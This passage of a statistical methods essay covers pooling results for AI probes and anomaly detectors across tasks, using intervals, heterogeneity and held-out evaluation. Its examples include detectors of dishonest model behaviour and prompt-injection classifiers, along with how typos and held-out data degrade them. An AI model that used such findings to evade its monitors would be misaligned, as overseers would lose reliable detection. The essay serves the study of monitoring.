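Suppose a probe has an average AUROC of 0.80 on five tasks. If τ is at the lower limit of its interval, about two thirds of tasks would have a true AUROC between 0.75 and 0.84. If τ is at the upper limit, about two thirds would have one between 0.49 and 0.94. Five tasks are too few to tell a dependable probe from one that often fails. Testing more examples on the same five tasks would not help, because the figures in the table are already calculated as if each task were measured perfectly.

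### The Knapp–Hartung adjustment

The uncertainty in τ also affects the confidence interval for the average. The usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the pooled estimate, with a standard error of √(1/Σwᵢ). This treats the estimated τ as if it were exact. The Knapp–Hartung adjustment, also named after Sidik and Jonkman, changes the formula in two ways. It calculates the standard error from the actual scatter of the results,

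SE(μ̂) = √(q / Σwᵢ), where q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂)² / (k − 1),

and it replaces 1.96 with a value from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. That value is 4.30 for three tasks, 2.26 for ten and 2.01 for fifty.

For the three invented tasks, the usual interval with the REML estimate is 0.63 to 0.97. The adjusted interval is 0.43 to 1.17, which extends past the maximum AUROC of 1 because the calculation uses raw AUROCs. Calculating the adjusted interval on the logit scale and converting it back gives 0.22 to 0.99. We can learn very little about the average over all tasks from three tasks this different.

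IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014) tested the adjustment in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, including on pools where one trial was much larger than the rest. They found that the standard DerSimonian–Laird analysis often produces the wrong rate of false positives and that the adjusted method does considerably better. The calculation is also easy. If sampling error is negligible, all the weights are equal and the adjusted interval is just

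mean ± t × SD / √k,

where SD is the standard deviation of the results. A paper with one score per dataset could add this interval to its table of averages in a single line.

The adjustment can make the interval too narrow when the results happen to agree closely. Suppose three tasks have AUROCs of 0.795, 0.800 and 0.805, each with a standard error of 0.02. The scatter is much smaller than sampling error would normally produce, so q is only 0.06. The adjusted interval is 0.80 ± 0.012, about half the width of the usual one, even though the close agreement can only be luck. *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (Röver, Knapp and Friede, 2015) examines a modified version that keeps q at 1 or above. In this example it gives 0.80 ± 0.050.

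Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017) conclude in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis* that the adjustment may be a suitable replacement for the standard method, but they advise reporting conventional results alongside it as a check. For probes, differences between tasks are usually much larger than sampling error, so q will rarely be far below 1 and the two adjusted versions should mostly agree.

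### A recent pool of three tasks

*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, November 2026) shows what these methods do with real data from three tasks. The study tested whether irrelevant information changes how three models judge texts. The models return choices, scores and probabilities instead of written answers. The tasks were to judge how funny short texts are, how helpful replies are and how good summaries are. Each task had one dataset of 1,500 pairs of texts to choose between and another of 1,500 texts to score.

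In one experiment, the researchers labelled one text in each pair as human-written and the other as AI-written, then swapped the labels. For the model Clef Flash, being labelled human instead of AI raised a text's probability by 3.6 percentage points on the humour task and 32.2 points on summaries, but lowered it by 0.2 points on helpfulness. All three estimates are precise, with intervals of about one point or less on either side.

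Agrawal and Mamidi pooled the three effects with REML and the modified Knapp–Hartung adjustment. The average was 11.8 points, with an interval from −32.2 to 55.8. With the normal critical value of 1.96 in place of the t value of 4.30, the interval would have been about −8 to 32. The pooled estimate provides almost no information about the average effect on other tasks, although the effect on summaries alone is large and well established.

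Three tasks can be enough to give a significant pooled effect when their results agree. Telling the model Jev that 80% of earlier readers preferred a text, instead of 20%, raised the text's probability by 12.7 to 13.7 points on each of three tasks. The pooled effect was 13.4 points, with an interval from 12.0 to 14.7. It was the only one of 45 pooled effects that remained significant after Agrawal and Mamidi corrected for 1,656 tests. They present their pooled effects as summaries of the three tasks they chose, which seems right, since close agreement on three tasks could still be a coincidence.

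### Why I² misleads for probes

Two pools in the same paper show a weakness of I². Both estimate how much a text's score changes when its label is "2" instead of "1".

| Model | Average effect, in points | τ, in points | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clef Flash | 0.06 | 0.10 | 65% |
| Perplexity Decider | −0.12 | 0.11 | 95% |

The effect varies between tasks by about a tenth of a percentage point for both models, which hardly matters in practice. I² is much higher for Perplexity Decider because its effects have smaller standard errors. Readers would usually take an I² of 95% to mean that the tasks differ enormously.

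Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) demonstrated the problem with simulations in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*. They started from 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, where I² was 19%, and simulated larger trials while keeping the true variation between them fixed. I² rose to 85% when the trials were 16 times as large and to 96% when they were 64 times as large. The estimates of τ² varied without a clear trend. In 99 real meta-analyses with some estimated heterogeneity, I² also tended to be higher where the studies were larger, even after they adjusted for differences in τ.

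Suppose probes have a typical AUROC of 0.80 and τ is 0.2 on the logit scale, so that about two thirds of tasks have a true AUROC between 0.77 and 0.83. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives the sampling variance s², and I² is approximately τ²/(τ² + s²).

| Examples per class | Standard error on the logit scale | I² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.278 | 34% |
| 500 | 0.087 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 0.028 | 98% |

The tasks differ equally in all three rows, but under rough guidelines in an older edition of the Cochrane handbook, the heterogeneity would count as perhaps unimportant or moderate in the first row and considerable in the last. Researchers who study probes can often generate more test questions easily, so they can raise I² almost at will.

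I² is also high when test sets are large, whether results differ a little or a lot between tasks. With 500 examples per class, a τ of 0.6 gives an I² of 98%, the same as in the last row of the table, but the middle two thirds of tasks would range from 0.69 to 0.88. Many probe papers use test sets of about this size, so most pools of their results will probably have an I² above 80%, whether the tool is fairly consistent or fails completely on some tasks.

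According to Rücker and colleagues, some reviewers refuse to pool studies when I² is above 50%, and others have proposed removing outlying trials until I² falls below a chosen level. Removing trials this way can go badly wrong because, as Higgins pointed out in reply, the most efficient way to lower I² may be to remove a large trial whose result is close to the average.

### Reporting τ in AUROC terms

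Rücker and colleagues recommend judging heterogeneity by τ, which has the same units as the effect size and does not systematically increase with the size or number of studies. For probes, τ is a standard deviation in logits, which most readers find hard to interpret, so a paper can convert μ̂ − τ and μ̂ + τ back to AUROC. If the logits are normally distributed, about two thirds of tasks have true effects in this range.

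| τ on the logit scale | Range when the average is 0.80 | Range when the average is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 to 0.92 | 0.87 to 0.98 |

The same τ corresponds to a narrower range of AUROCs when the average AUROC, A, is high, so a paper should report the range as well as τ. When τ is small, the spread in AUROC is approximately τ × A(1 − A). For example, if the average is 0.80 and τ is 0.2, the spread is about 0.03.

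Rücker and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance how much variation would matter. Someone analyzing probe results might decide that an average is an adequate summary if most tasks' scores are within 0.03 of it, but not if the scores range from 0.60 to 0.92. The right limit depends on the use, since a monitoring tool needs more consistency than a research tool whose output someone will check by hand.

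*From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement for I² that doesn't depend on sample size, but it was designed for outcomes such as blood pressure, where each study reports a mean and a standard deviation. For AUROC, the converted range seems simpler.

A value of τ applies only to the effect size it was estimated for. *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram* (Davis, 2026) compared Bayesian and standard classifiers that tell from brain recordings whether someone is imagining moving the left or the right hand. Davis pooled the differences between the two kinds of classifier over 20 datasets, with the Knapp–Hartung adjustment, and found little heterogeneity on any measure, including AUROC. Differences in difficulty between datasets cancel out in such comparisons, so a small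 τ for the difference between two probes is little evidence that either probe works consistently.

### Ten datasets in two clusters

The anomaly detection results of Johnston and colleagues show what can go wrong even with a sensible scale and estimator. Here are their average AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, in ascending order.

| Dataset | AUROC | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.415 | −0.34 |
| Population | 0.494 | −0.02 |
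| Hemisphere | 0.524 | 0.10 |
| Sentiment | 0.528 | 0.11 |
| NLI | 0.529 | 0.12 |
| Modular addition | 0.890 | 2.09 |
| Subtraction | 0.898 | 2.18 |
| Multiplication | 0.921 | 2.46 |
| Addition | 0.932 | 2.62 |
| Squaring | 0.971 | 3.51 |

The mean of the logits is 1.28, which converts back to an AUROC of 0.78, and their standard deviation is 1.42. The paper's table has no standard errors, so this calculation treats sampling error as negligible and uses the standard deviation as the estimate of τ. With 500 examples per class, sampling error would contribute only about 0.01 to the total variance of 2.01. Variation between finetuning runs could be larger, but it can't be estimated from these scores.

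With the Knapp–Hartung adjustment, the 95% interval for the average is 0.57 to 0.91. The interval for τ is 0.97 to 2.59. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculations rely on the ten datasets being independent and the five on arithmetic are closely related.

Converted to AUROC, the range within one τ of the mean is 0.47 to 0.94. This range correctly shows that performance varies a great deal, but the mean is misleading because the scores form two clusters. The mean of 0.78 falls between them, at least 0.11 from every score. Differences between the two clusters account for 92% of the variation in the logits.

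A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would put about half of all tasks between 0.53 and 0.89, where none of the ten scores lie. The assumption of normality behind REML and the usual reading of τ is therefore doubtful here. The best scores that Johnston and colleagues list for each dataset also show a gap, ranging from 0.56 to 0.74 in the lower cluster and equalling 1.00 for all five datasets in the upper one, so averaging good and bad detectors does not fully explain it.

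On Mistral 7B, the scores for the same datasets are spread more evenly between 0.49 and 0.96, so a normal distribution is at least plausible. Their mean converts to 0.84 and their standard deviation is 1.03. Someone who saw only the two models' means and standard deviations would conclude that Mistral's results are somewhat higher and less variable than Llama's, and would miss that Llama's fall into two groups.

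An analyst should therefore list or plot the individual results before relying on τ. If the results form two clear clusters, estimating each one separately and asking what distinguishes them is more informative than reporting a single average. Here, the upper cluster contains exactly the arithmetic datasets. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* points out that summarising very different studies in words instead of pooling them can be just as hard and may be more subjective.

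### Agreement and contradiction among 126 software agents

Neither I² nor τ shows whether effects point in the same direction. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point with a much larger collection of results, drawn from 64,380 attempts by AI agents to fix real software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The attempts came from 126 configurations, each combining a language model with a framework that supplies its tools and workflow. Earlier studies had drawn rules, such as that successful agents make fewer errors, from one framework or a few similar ones, and the team wanted to know whether these rules hold elsewhere.

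They treated each configuration as a separate study and used the rank-biserial correlation to measure how strongly a feature of the agent's behaviour was associated with success in each one. This correlation equals 2A − 1, where A is the AUROC, here the chance that a random successful attempt has a lower value of the feature than a random failed one. They then pooled the correlations from the 119 configurations with enough successes and failures.

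| Feature | Average correlation | I² | Lower values go with success | Higher values go with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of returning to earlier patterns of action | 0.26 | 90% | 113 | 3 |
| Share of actions spent exploring the code | 0.02 | 89% | 61 | 44 |
| Error rate | 0.01 | 69% | 47 | 48 |

The first two features have almost the same I². For the first, less repetition goes with success in nearly all configurations, and only the strength of the association varies among them. For the second, exploring less goes with success in 61 configurations and with failure in 44. A rule based on the second feature would therefore mislead many developers, while one based on the first would get the direction right for most. The error rate has the lowest I² of the three, yet its effects are the most evenly split between positive and negative.

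Ma and colleagues therefore report the number of positive and negative effects next to I². They describe this count as independent of how precisely each effect is estimated, which is too strong. If the error rate had no true effect in any configuration, sampling error would still split the signs about evenly. The I² of 69% is evidence that some of the disagreement is real, but the count alone is not. Counting only the configurations whose confidence intervals exclude zero would be more convincing. The configurations are also not independent, because 33 of them share one framework and all of them were tested on the same set of problems.

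This kind of count is also useful for comparing detectors or models. Anomaly detectors have a higher average AUROC on Mistral than on Llama, but each model has the higher score on five of the ten datasets. Mistral's higher average comes mainly from Population, Hemisphere and NLI, where it leads by 0.21 to 0.42, while Llama never leads by more than 0.07. The comparison is rough because Johnston and colleagues tried two weak detectors only on Mistral, which may have lowered its averages.

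## Predicting the result on a new task or model

A developer about to use a detector on a new task can calculate a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true effect on a new task similar to those already tested. The interval accounts for τ and for the errors in the estimates of both τ and the average. A range of one or two τ either side of the published average leaves out those errors, so it understates the uncertainty about the next result.

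### Deriving the interval

Suppose an analyst knew μ and τ exactly. The true effect on a new task would be a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and 95% of draws would fall within 1.96τ of μ. In practice the analyst has only an estimate of the mean, μ̂, with standard error SE. The new effect can differ from μ̂ because the new task departs from the average, which contributes a variance of τ², and because μ̂ is not quite equal to μ, which contributes SE². The two errors are independent, so their variances add. The 95% prediction interval is therefore

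μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE²).

The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution and is larger than 1.96, to allow for the error in τ. Higgins and colleagues proposed this formula in 2009. They argue that people generally review past research to use it in future, so predictions are among the most important results of a meta-analysis.

The confidence interval for the mean, μ̂ ± t × SE, leaves out τ². Testing more tasks reduces SE, so the confidence interval can become arbitrarily narrow, but the prediction interval always extends at least about 1.96τ on either side of μ̂. The next table assumes an average AUROC of 0.80, a τ of 0.5 on the logit scale and negligible sampling error.

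| Number of tasks | 95% confidence interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.68 to 0.88 | 0.47 to 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.55 to 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.59 to 0.92 |
| 200 | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.91 |

With more than about 20 tasks, almost all the width of the prediction interval comes from real variation. Only a more consistent probe or a narrower definition of the task could reduce it.

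In medicine, the two intervals can differ widely. *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) describes seven trials of topical steroids for nasal polyps. On average, the steroids reduced symptoms by 0.51 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.96. The prediction interval runs from a reduction of 1.60 to an increase of 0.58, and the estimated chance of no benefit or harm in a new setting is about 15%. The paper also covers 479 Cochrane meta-analyses with a statistically significant average effect and some estimated heterogeneity. In 72% of them, the prediction interval included the possibility of no effect.

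The formula predicts the true AUROC on a new task. A score measured on a small test set varies more, so predicting it requires adding its sampling variance, s², under the square root. Based on the ten tasks in the table, the predicted range for a new task is 0.55 to 0.93 for the true AUROC and 0.51 to 0.94 for a score measured on 50 examples per class.

### Degrees of freedom and the number of tasks

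Statisticians disagree about the multiplier. Higgins and colleagues took it from a t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of studies, and called this a compromise. IntHout and colleagues use k − 1, as do Deeks and colleagues in the current Cochrane handbook. The choice hardly matters with ten tasks, where the multiplier is 2.31 with k − 2 and 2.26 with k − 1, but with three tasks the multiplier is 12.71 with k − 2 and 4.30 with k − 1.

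For probes, k − 1 seems the better choice. Higgins and colleagues note that k − 1 degrees of freedom are available to someone who observes a sample directly, whereas a meta-analyst sees the true effects only through sampling error. Researchers who test a probe on hundreds of examples per class usually see the true effects almost directly. If sampling error is negligible and the effects are normally distributed, the formula with k − 1 becomes the exact textbook interval for the next draw from a normal distribution,

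mean ± t × SD × √(1 + 1/k).

The Knapp–Hartung confidence interval uses the same multiplier, so the two intervals are also consistent with each other.

Researchers also disagree about how many studies the interval needs. Partlett and Riley (2016) tested prediction intervals by simulation in *Random effects meta‐analysis*. According to Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Partlett and Riley concluded that intervals of this type perform well with as few as five studies, provided that I² is above 30% and the studies are similar in size. Many pools of probe results would meet both conditions. Deeks and colleagues also suggest a minimum of about five studies.

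Mátrai and colleagues advise against reporting a prediction interval for fewer than 15 studies, or fewer than 30 if I² is below 50%. They object to how people read the 95% figure, which is an average over many repetitions of the whole meta-analysis. In simulations, they measured the share of true effects that each interval covered. In one scenario with five highly varied studies, intervals from a bootstrap method covered about 95% of the true effects on average. But 60% of these intervals covered more than 99%, and a few covered only 20% to 60%.

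A prediction interval from a few tasks is therefore usually too wide and occasionally far too narrow, and its user can't tell which. Mátrai and colleagues think this helps explain why so many of the intervals that IntHout and colleagues calculated included the null value, since meta-analyses in that database typically had only about four studies.

Papers on probes often use 10 or 12 datasets, which falls between the two recommendations. An interval still seems worth reporting, because the usual alternative is an average with no range, but it may not contain the scores for 95% of all tasks. With fewer than five tasks, it's better just to list the scores.

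### The ten datasets again

The anomaly detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B had a mean logit of 1.28 over ten datasets, with an estimated τ² of 2.01. The squared standard error of the mean is a tenth of that, or 0.20, and the multiplier for nine degrees of freedom is 2.26. The prediction interval on the logit scale is

1.28 ± 2.26 × √(2.01 + 0.20) = 1.28 ± 3.36,

which runs from −2.08 to 4.64. Here it is in AUROC, next to three other intervals from the same data.

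| What the interval should contain | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| The average over all comparable datasets | 0.57 to 0.91 |
| The result on a new dataset, with k − 1 degrees of freedom | 0.11 to 0.99 |
| The result on a new dataset, with k − 2 degrees of freedom | 0.10 to 0.99 |
| At least 95% of all comparable datasets | 0.03 to 0.998 |

The last row is a tolerance interval, which Mátrai and colleagues describe as a more ambitious alternative. People often read a prediction interval as if it were a tolerance interval. With ten datasets, the tolerance interval covers nearly the whole scale.

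The data are fairly good evidence that the detectors beat chance on average, but they are almost no help in predicting how well the detectors would do on the next dataset. A developer might find a probability easier to use. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, propose reporting the expected proportion of comparable studies with a relevant benefit or harm. For a detector, the equivalent is the proportion of new tasks on which its AUROC would be too low to be useful. The same normal model and t-distribution give a 39% chance that the AUROC on the next dataset is below 0.70 and a 21% chance that it is below 0.50.

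Both figures are rough because the ten scores form two clusters, a high one for arithmetic and a low one for everything else. The lower limit of 0.11 is especially hard to believe, because a score that low would require a strong signal in the wrong direction, and four of the five low scores are within 0.03 of chance. The interval reaches that low only because a symmetric curve wide enough to include the high cluster must also extend well below the low one.

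Two clusters don't necessarily make the interval miss more often. In simulations by Mátrai and colleagues, average coverage was about the same for distributions with two peaks as for a normal distribution. But the interval doesn't show that scores in the middle are unlikely. Its centre also depends on the mix of datasets, which happened to be half arithmetic. If nine out of ten future tasks have nothing to do with arithmetic, 1.28 is the wrong centre, and adding more datasets in the old mix won't correct it.

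Higgins and colleagues discuss replacing the normal distribution with a mixture, which allows for studies that belong to unknown groups, but such models need far more than ten results. Another option is to assume no particular shape and use Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at least 95% of any distribution lies within 4.47 standard deviations of its mean. Here that gives a range from 0.006 to 0.9995, even treating the estimated mean and τ as exact.

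### Holding out a whole dataset

Researchers can also measure performance on unfamiliar data directly. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, they train a probe on all but one of their datasets, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this for each dataset. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) used this method to test probes that classify users' messages as malicious or harmless from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Their 29 public datasets contain 168,440 messages, including attempts to override a model's instructions, requests for harmful help, customer-support questions and Python exercises. They tested five types of probe, from a linear classifier that reads only the last token of the message to neural networks that read all of it.

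In ordinary cross-validation, which splits the combined data at random, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998. On held-out datasets, the five probes' average AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. These averages include only seven datasets, because the other 22 are entirely malicious or entirely harmless and AUROC requires both classes.

Accuracy at a fixed threshold can be calculated for all 29 datasets. It fell from above 99% to between 77.5% and 82.1%, depending on the probe, with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points across the held-out datasets. Accuracy varied far more between datasets than between probes. The next table shows two of the probes on the seven datasets with both classes.

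| Held-out dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, linear probe | Accuracy, neural network averaging over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.5% | 94.4% |
| Jailbreak Classification | 50% | 94.4% | 95.3% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 76.6% | 82.6% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| BIPIA | 95% | 40.4% | 32.9% |
| AgentDojo | 99% | 21.7% | 84.0% |

The probes did worst on a dataset of harmless conversations in which an assistant uses software tools. All five were less than 3% accurate there, flagging more than 97% of the messages as malicious.

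David and colleagues attribute the drop to correlations between intent and superficial features in the datasets. Most of the datasets contain only one class, so a probe can do well in ordinary cross-validation partly by recognising which dataset a message comes from, which doesn't help on a new dataset. The threshold explains only part of the drop. Even when the team reset it for each of the seven datasets to flag 1% of harmless messages, the linear probe caught an average of 38.9% of malicious ones, compared with 97.4% in ordinary cross-validation.

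These results show why the choice of input to the prediction formula matters so much. Scores from random splits measure how well a probe does on datasets it has already seen, so an interval built from them would be narrow and centred far too high. Held-out scores measure the quantity that a developer cares about. For the linear probe, the seven held-out AUROCs have a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.16. On the raw scale, the formula puts the lower limit for an eighth dataset just below 0.4. For the probe that uses attention to weight the tokens, with a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.06, the lower limit is about 0.77. (Both upper limits exceed 1, so the logit scale would be preferable for an actual analysis.)

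The formula gives a range for the result on a thirtieth dataset, which the direct test does not. Holding out each dataset shows only what happened on those 29 collections of text, though it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The formula assumes that the results are normally distributed and independent. The held-out scores are probably somewhat correlated, because any two of the 29 training runs share 27 datasets.

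Researchers should hold out closely related datasets together. For example, three of the quirky datasets share a table of cities, so holding out one while training on the other two would be an easy test.

Many meta-analyses include a leave-one-out analysis, which removes one result from the pool and recalculates the average. Davis used it to check whether any single dataset of brain recordings drove the pooled comparison of classifiers. Unlike leave-one-out cross-validation, this analysis doesn't retrain the classifiers, so it provides no evidence about transfer.

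### Whether new tasks resemble the old ones

Both the formula and the held-out test are informative about a new task only if that task is comparable to the old ones. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. The effects on a set of tasks are exchangeable, even if the true effects differ, when someone who knows what the tasks are but has not seen the results has no reason to expect a higher score on one than on another.

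Higgins and colleagues describe exchangeability as a judgement about how similar the studies are. They stress that it does not require the studies to be a random sample from some population, which would be unrealistic because researchers design each new study in response to earlier ones. When people know of a feature that matters, they can adjust for it and apply the judgement to the differences that remain. *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe* warns that nobody can verify the exchangeability assumption for a meta-analysis.

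The Llama data show what can happen when the assumption is wrong. Suppose Johnston and colleagues had tested only the five arithmetic datasets. The logits of their scores have a mean of 2.57 and a standard deviation of 0.57, so the prediction interval for a new dataset would be 0.70 to 0.99. The other five datasets all scored 0.53 or lower. The interval might have been good for a sixth arithmetic dataset, but no one could have predicted from the arithmetic scores alone that it would fail for questions on sentiment or cities.

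Deployment tasks could differ from existing benchmarks at least as much as sentiment tasks differ from arithmetic. Researchers choose benchmark tasks that have known answers and are easy to produce in bulk, which favours short questions with a yes-or-no answer. Johnston and colleagues expect real tasks to differ systematically from theirs, and they think detectors' performance will probably change systematically too, possibly falling to chance. They recommend testing on benchmarks much closer to the intended use.

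Choosing datasets by a fixed rule helps a little, because it stops researchers from picking datasets that suit their method, but it can't make the available datasets resemble the ones that matter in practice. Davis, for example, included every available dataset with at least eight participants, unless it was part of another dataset.

The interval from 0.11 to 0.99 is for a new dataset on the same Llama model. An interval for a new dataset and a new model must also include, under the square root, the variance between models and any interaction between models and datasets. Johnston and colleagues tested only two models, which leaves one degree of freedom for estimating the variance between models, so the multiplier is 12.71.

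On the Population dataset, the detectors' average AUROC was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, so the Mistral average would have been a very poor predictor of the Llama one. Johnston and colleagues point out that Llama is the more capable model and ask whether training on more text makes anomalies harder to detect. They can't tell from two models, and they cite earlier work in which detection became easier as models grew.

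If there is such a trend, later models are not exchangeable with earlier ones, and an interval based on the earlier ones would be too optimistic. One partial check is to sort the published results by model age, calculate the interval from the older models alone, and count how many newer results fall inside it. A few results below the interval would be a clear warning, but passing the check would not show that the next generation of models will behave like the last.

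### Averages and worst-case claims

Christiano, Cotra and Xu set a much stricter standard in the original 2021 ELK report, which sought a method that works in the worst case. They developed ideas through a kind of game in which one player proposes a strategy for training an honest reporter, and the other tries to describe a plausible situation in which the strategy would produce a dishonest one. If the second player succeeds, the first has to revise the strategy, however well it might work elsewhere.

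From this point of view, a high pooled AUROC is weak evidence. Quirky models let researchers test a method where the model's output is wrong, but only on questions they chose because they could check the answers. Every result in a meta-analysis comes from a task like that, whereas the ELK problem concerns tasks where nobody can check the answer. The dispute is over whether the two kinds of task are exchangeable, and a prediction interval can't settle it because the interval applies to the second kind only if they are.

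Collected results can still refute a worst-case claim. On the sentiment dataset, where Llama did learn the quirk, no detector scored above 0.74. This is enough to reject the claim that these detectors work reliably on every quirky model. The individual results are more useful here than their average, which can hide a failure among many successes. Pooling can then show how common such failures are.

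Pooling cannot prove that a method always works. A 95% prediction interval leaves out 5% of tasks by design, and even an unbroken run of successes leaves room for failures. If a detector works on 12 tasks drawn at random from all those of interest, it could still fail on up to 22% of the full set, since a detector with that failure rate would succeed on all 12 about 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 successes in a row, and benchmark tasks are not drawn at random.

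AUROC also averages over the examples within each task. David and colleagues added about three typos to each message, such as a wrong letter or a missing full stop. The linear probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of malicious messages it caught while flagging 1% of harmless ones fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The team points out that an attacker could make the same changes on purpose, without any access to the model. An attacker will look for the inputs on which the detector does worst, and an average over typical inputs is a poor guide to those.

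This limitation is more serious when a single failure would do more harm. Johnston and colleagues distinguish two situations. In one, developers can collect anomalies as they occur and use them to gradually improve the detector. In the other, they have to catch the bad behaviour the first time it appears. In the first situation, pooled results provide most of what a developer needs, because the average indicates how much the detector will help over many tasks and the prediction interval how much this may vary. In the second, a prediction interval that reaches down to chance is a good reason not to rely on the detector. A high lower limit would be encouraging, but the developer would still need some reason to believe the detector works in cases unlike any researchers have tested.

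## Explaining why results differ

If a prediction interval reaches down to chance, a developer can expect the detector to fail on some tasks but can't tell which ones. The developer can use subgroup analysis and meta-regression to look for moderators that go with higher or lower scores. A good moderator would narrow the prediction interval and might also suggest why the detector fails.

### Subgroup analysis and meta-regression

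In a subgroup analysis, the analyst splits the results by some feature, pools each group separately and compares the averages. Comparing two averages requires the standard error of their difference, √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Suppose two groups of tasks have average logits of 0.60 and 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.25. The first average is significantly above chance and the second is not, but the difference is only 0.20 with a standard error of 0.35, so there is little evidence that the groups differ.

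Meta-regression adds the feature to the random-effects model:

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ.

If xᵢ is 1 for arithmetic tasks and 0 for all others, β₀ is the average effect on the other tasks and β₁ is the difference between the two groups. The moderator can also be a number, such as the depth of the layer that a probe reads, and further moderators add further terms. The remaining variation between tasks, uᵢ, now has a smaller variance if the moderator is useful. This variance is the residual τ², and the share of heterogeneity that the moderator explains is

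(τ² − residual τ²) / τ².

Ten datasets are very few for testing a moderator. If they split evenly into two groups and the residual τ is 0.5 on the logit scale, the groups must differ by at least 0.73 logits for the difference to be significant, which is the gap between AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.89. With eight datasets in one group and two in the other, they must differ by at least 0.91. A common rule of thumb is to have ten results per moderator, and results that share a dataset shouldn't count separately. Testing many moderators also raises the risk of false positives. If ten moderators have no real effect, testing each at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant.

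Confounding is harder to fix. Nobody assigns features to datasets at random, so arithmetic datasets also tend to have shorter questions, simpler wording and answers that a script can generate. Meta-regression can separate the effects of two features only if some datasets have one without the other.

### Arithmetic and the two clusters

The anomaly detection scores of Johnston and colleagues fell into two clusters on Llama, with all five arithmetic datasets in the higher one. The next table shows, for both of their models, a meta-regression of the scores on whether the dataset is arithmetic. As before, it treats sampling error as negligible.

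| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC, five other datasets | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Mean AUROC, five arithmetic datasets | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Difference in logits (95% interval) | 2.58 (1.96 to 3.20) | 1.35 (0.19 to 2.51) |
| τ without the moderator | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Residual τ | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Heterogeneity explained | 91% | 41% |

Separating arithmetic from the other tasks makes the prediction for a new dataset on Llama much more useful. The prediction interval was 0.11 to 0.99, and it is now 0.82 to 0.97 for arithmetic and 0.25 to 0.74 for everything else. These intervals assume that both groups have the same residual τ, which is doubtful because the logits of the arithmetic scores are nearly three times as spread out as those of the other scores.

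The gap was visible before anyone ran this regression, so its significance should be interpreted cautiously. Assigning the ten Llama scores at random would put the five arithmetic datasets in the top five places once in 252 times. But the datasets form only five groups when sorted by source, and the arithmetic group would rank first by chance one time in five.

### Rival explanations for the low scores

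The clusters differ in more than task type. Llama's failure to learn some of the quirks and an extreme shift in the labels of two datasets could also explain low scores. In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard test examples. A detector trained on the easy examples could then flag every test example as anomalous, whichever character was in the prompt.

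| Dataset | Llama learned the quirk | Extreme label shift | AUROC on Llama | AUROC on Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic datasets | Yes | No | 0.89 to 0.97 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Sentiment | Yes | No | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Population | Yes | Yes | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| NLI | No | No | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Hemisphere | No | No | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| SciQ | No | Yes | 0.42 | 0.52 |

Taken alone, learning the quirk explains 34% of the heterogeneity on Llama and label shift explains 21%, compared with 91% for task type. These shares overlap because no arithmetic dataset has a label shift or an unlearned quirk. When task type is already in the model, learning the quirk adds only 0.09 logits, with an interval from −0.89 to 1.06. This doesn't show that learning the quirk is irrelevant, because the estimate rests entirely on five datasets that all scored close to chance. A proper test would need an arithmetic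 dataset on which Llama failed to learn the quirk.

Comparing the two models on the same dataset is more informative, since the questions and the label shift stay the same. Mistral learned the quirk on NLI, Hemisphere and SciQ, while Llama did not, and Mistral's scores are higher by 0.21, 0.28 and 0.11. This fits the idea that detectors need a well-learned quirk, but the results on Population and modular addition do not. Both models learned the quirk on Population, yet their scores differ by 0.42, the largest gap of any dataset. Only Llama learned it on modular addition, yet the scores are nearly the same, at 0.89 and 0.88.

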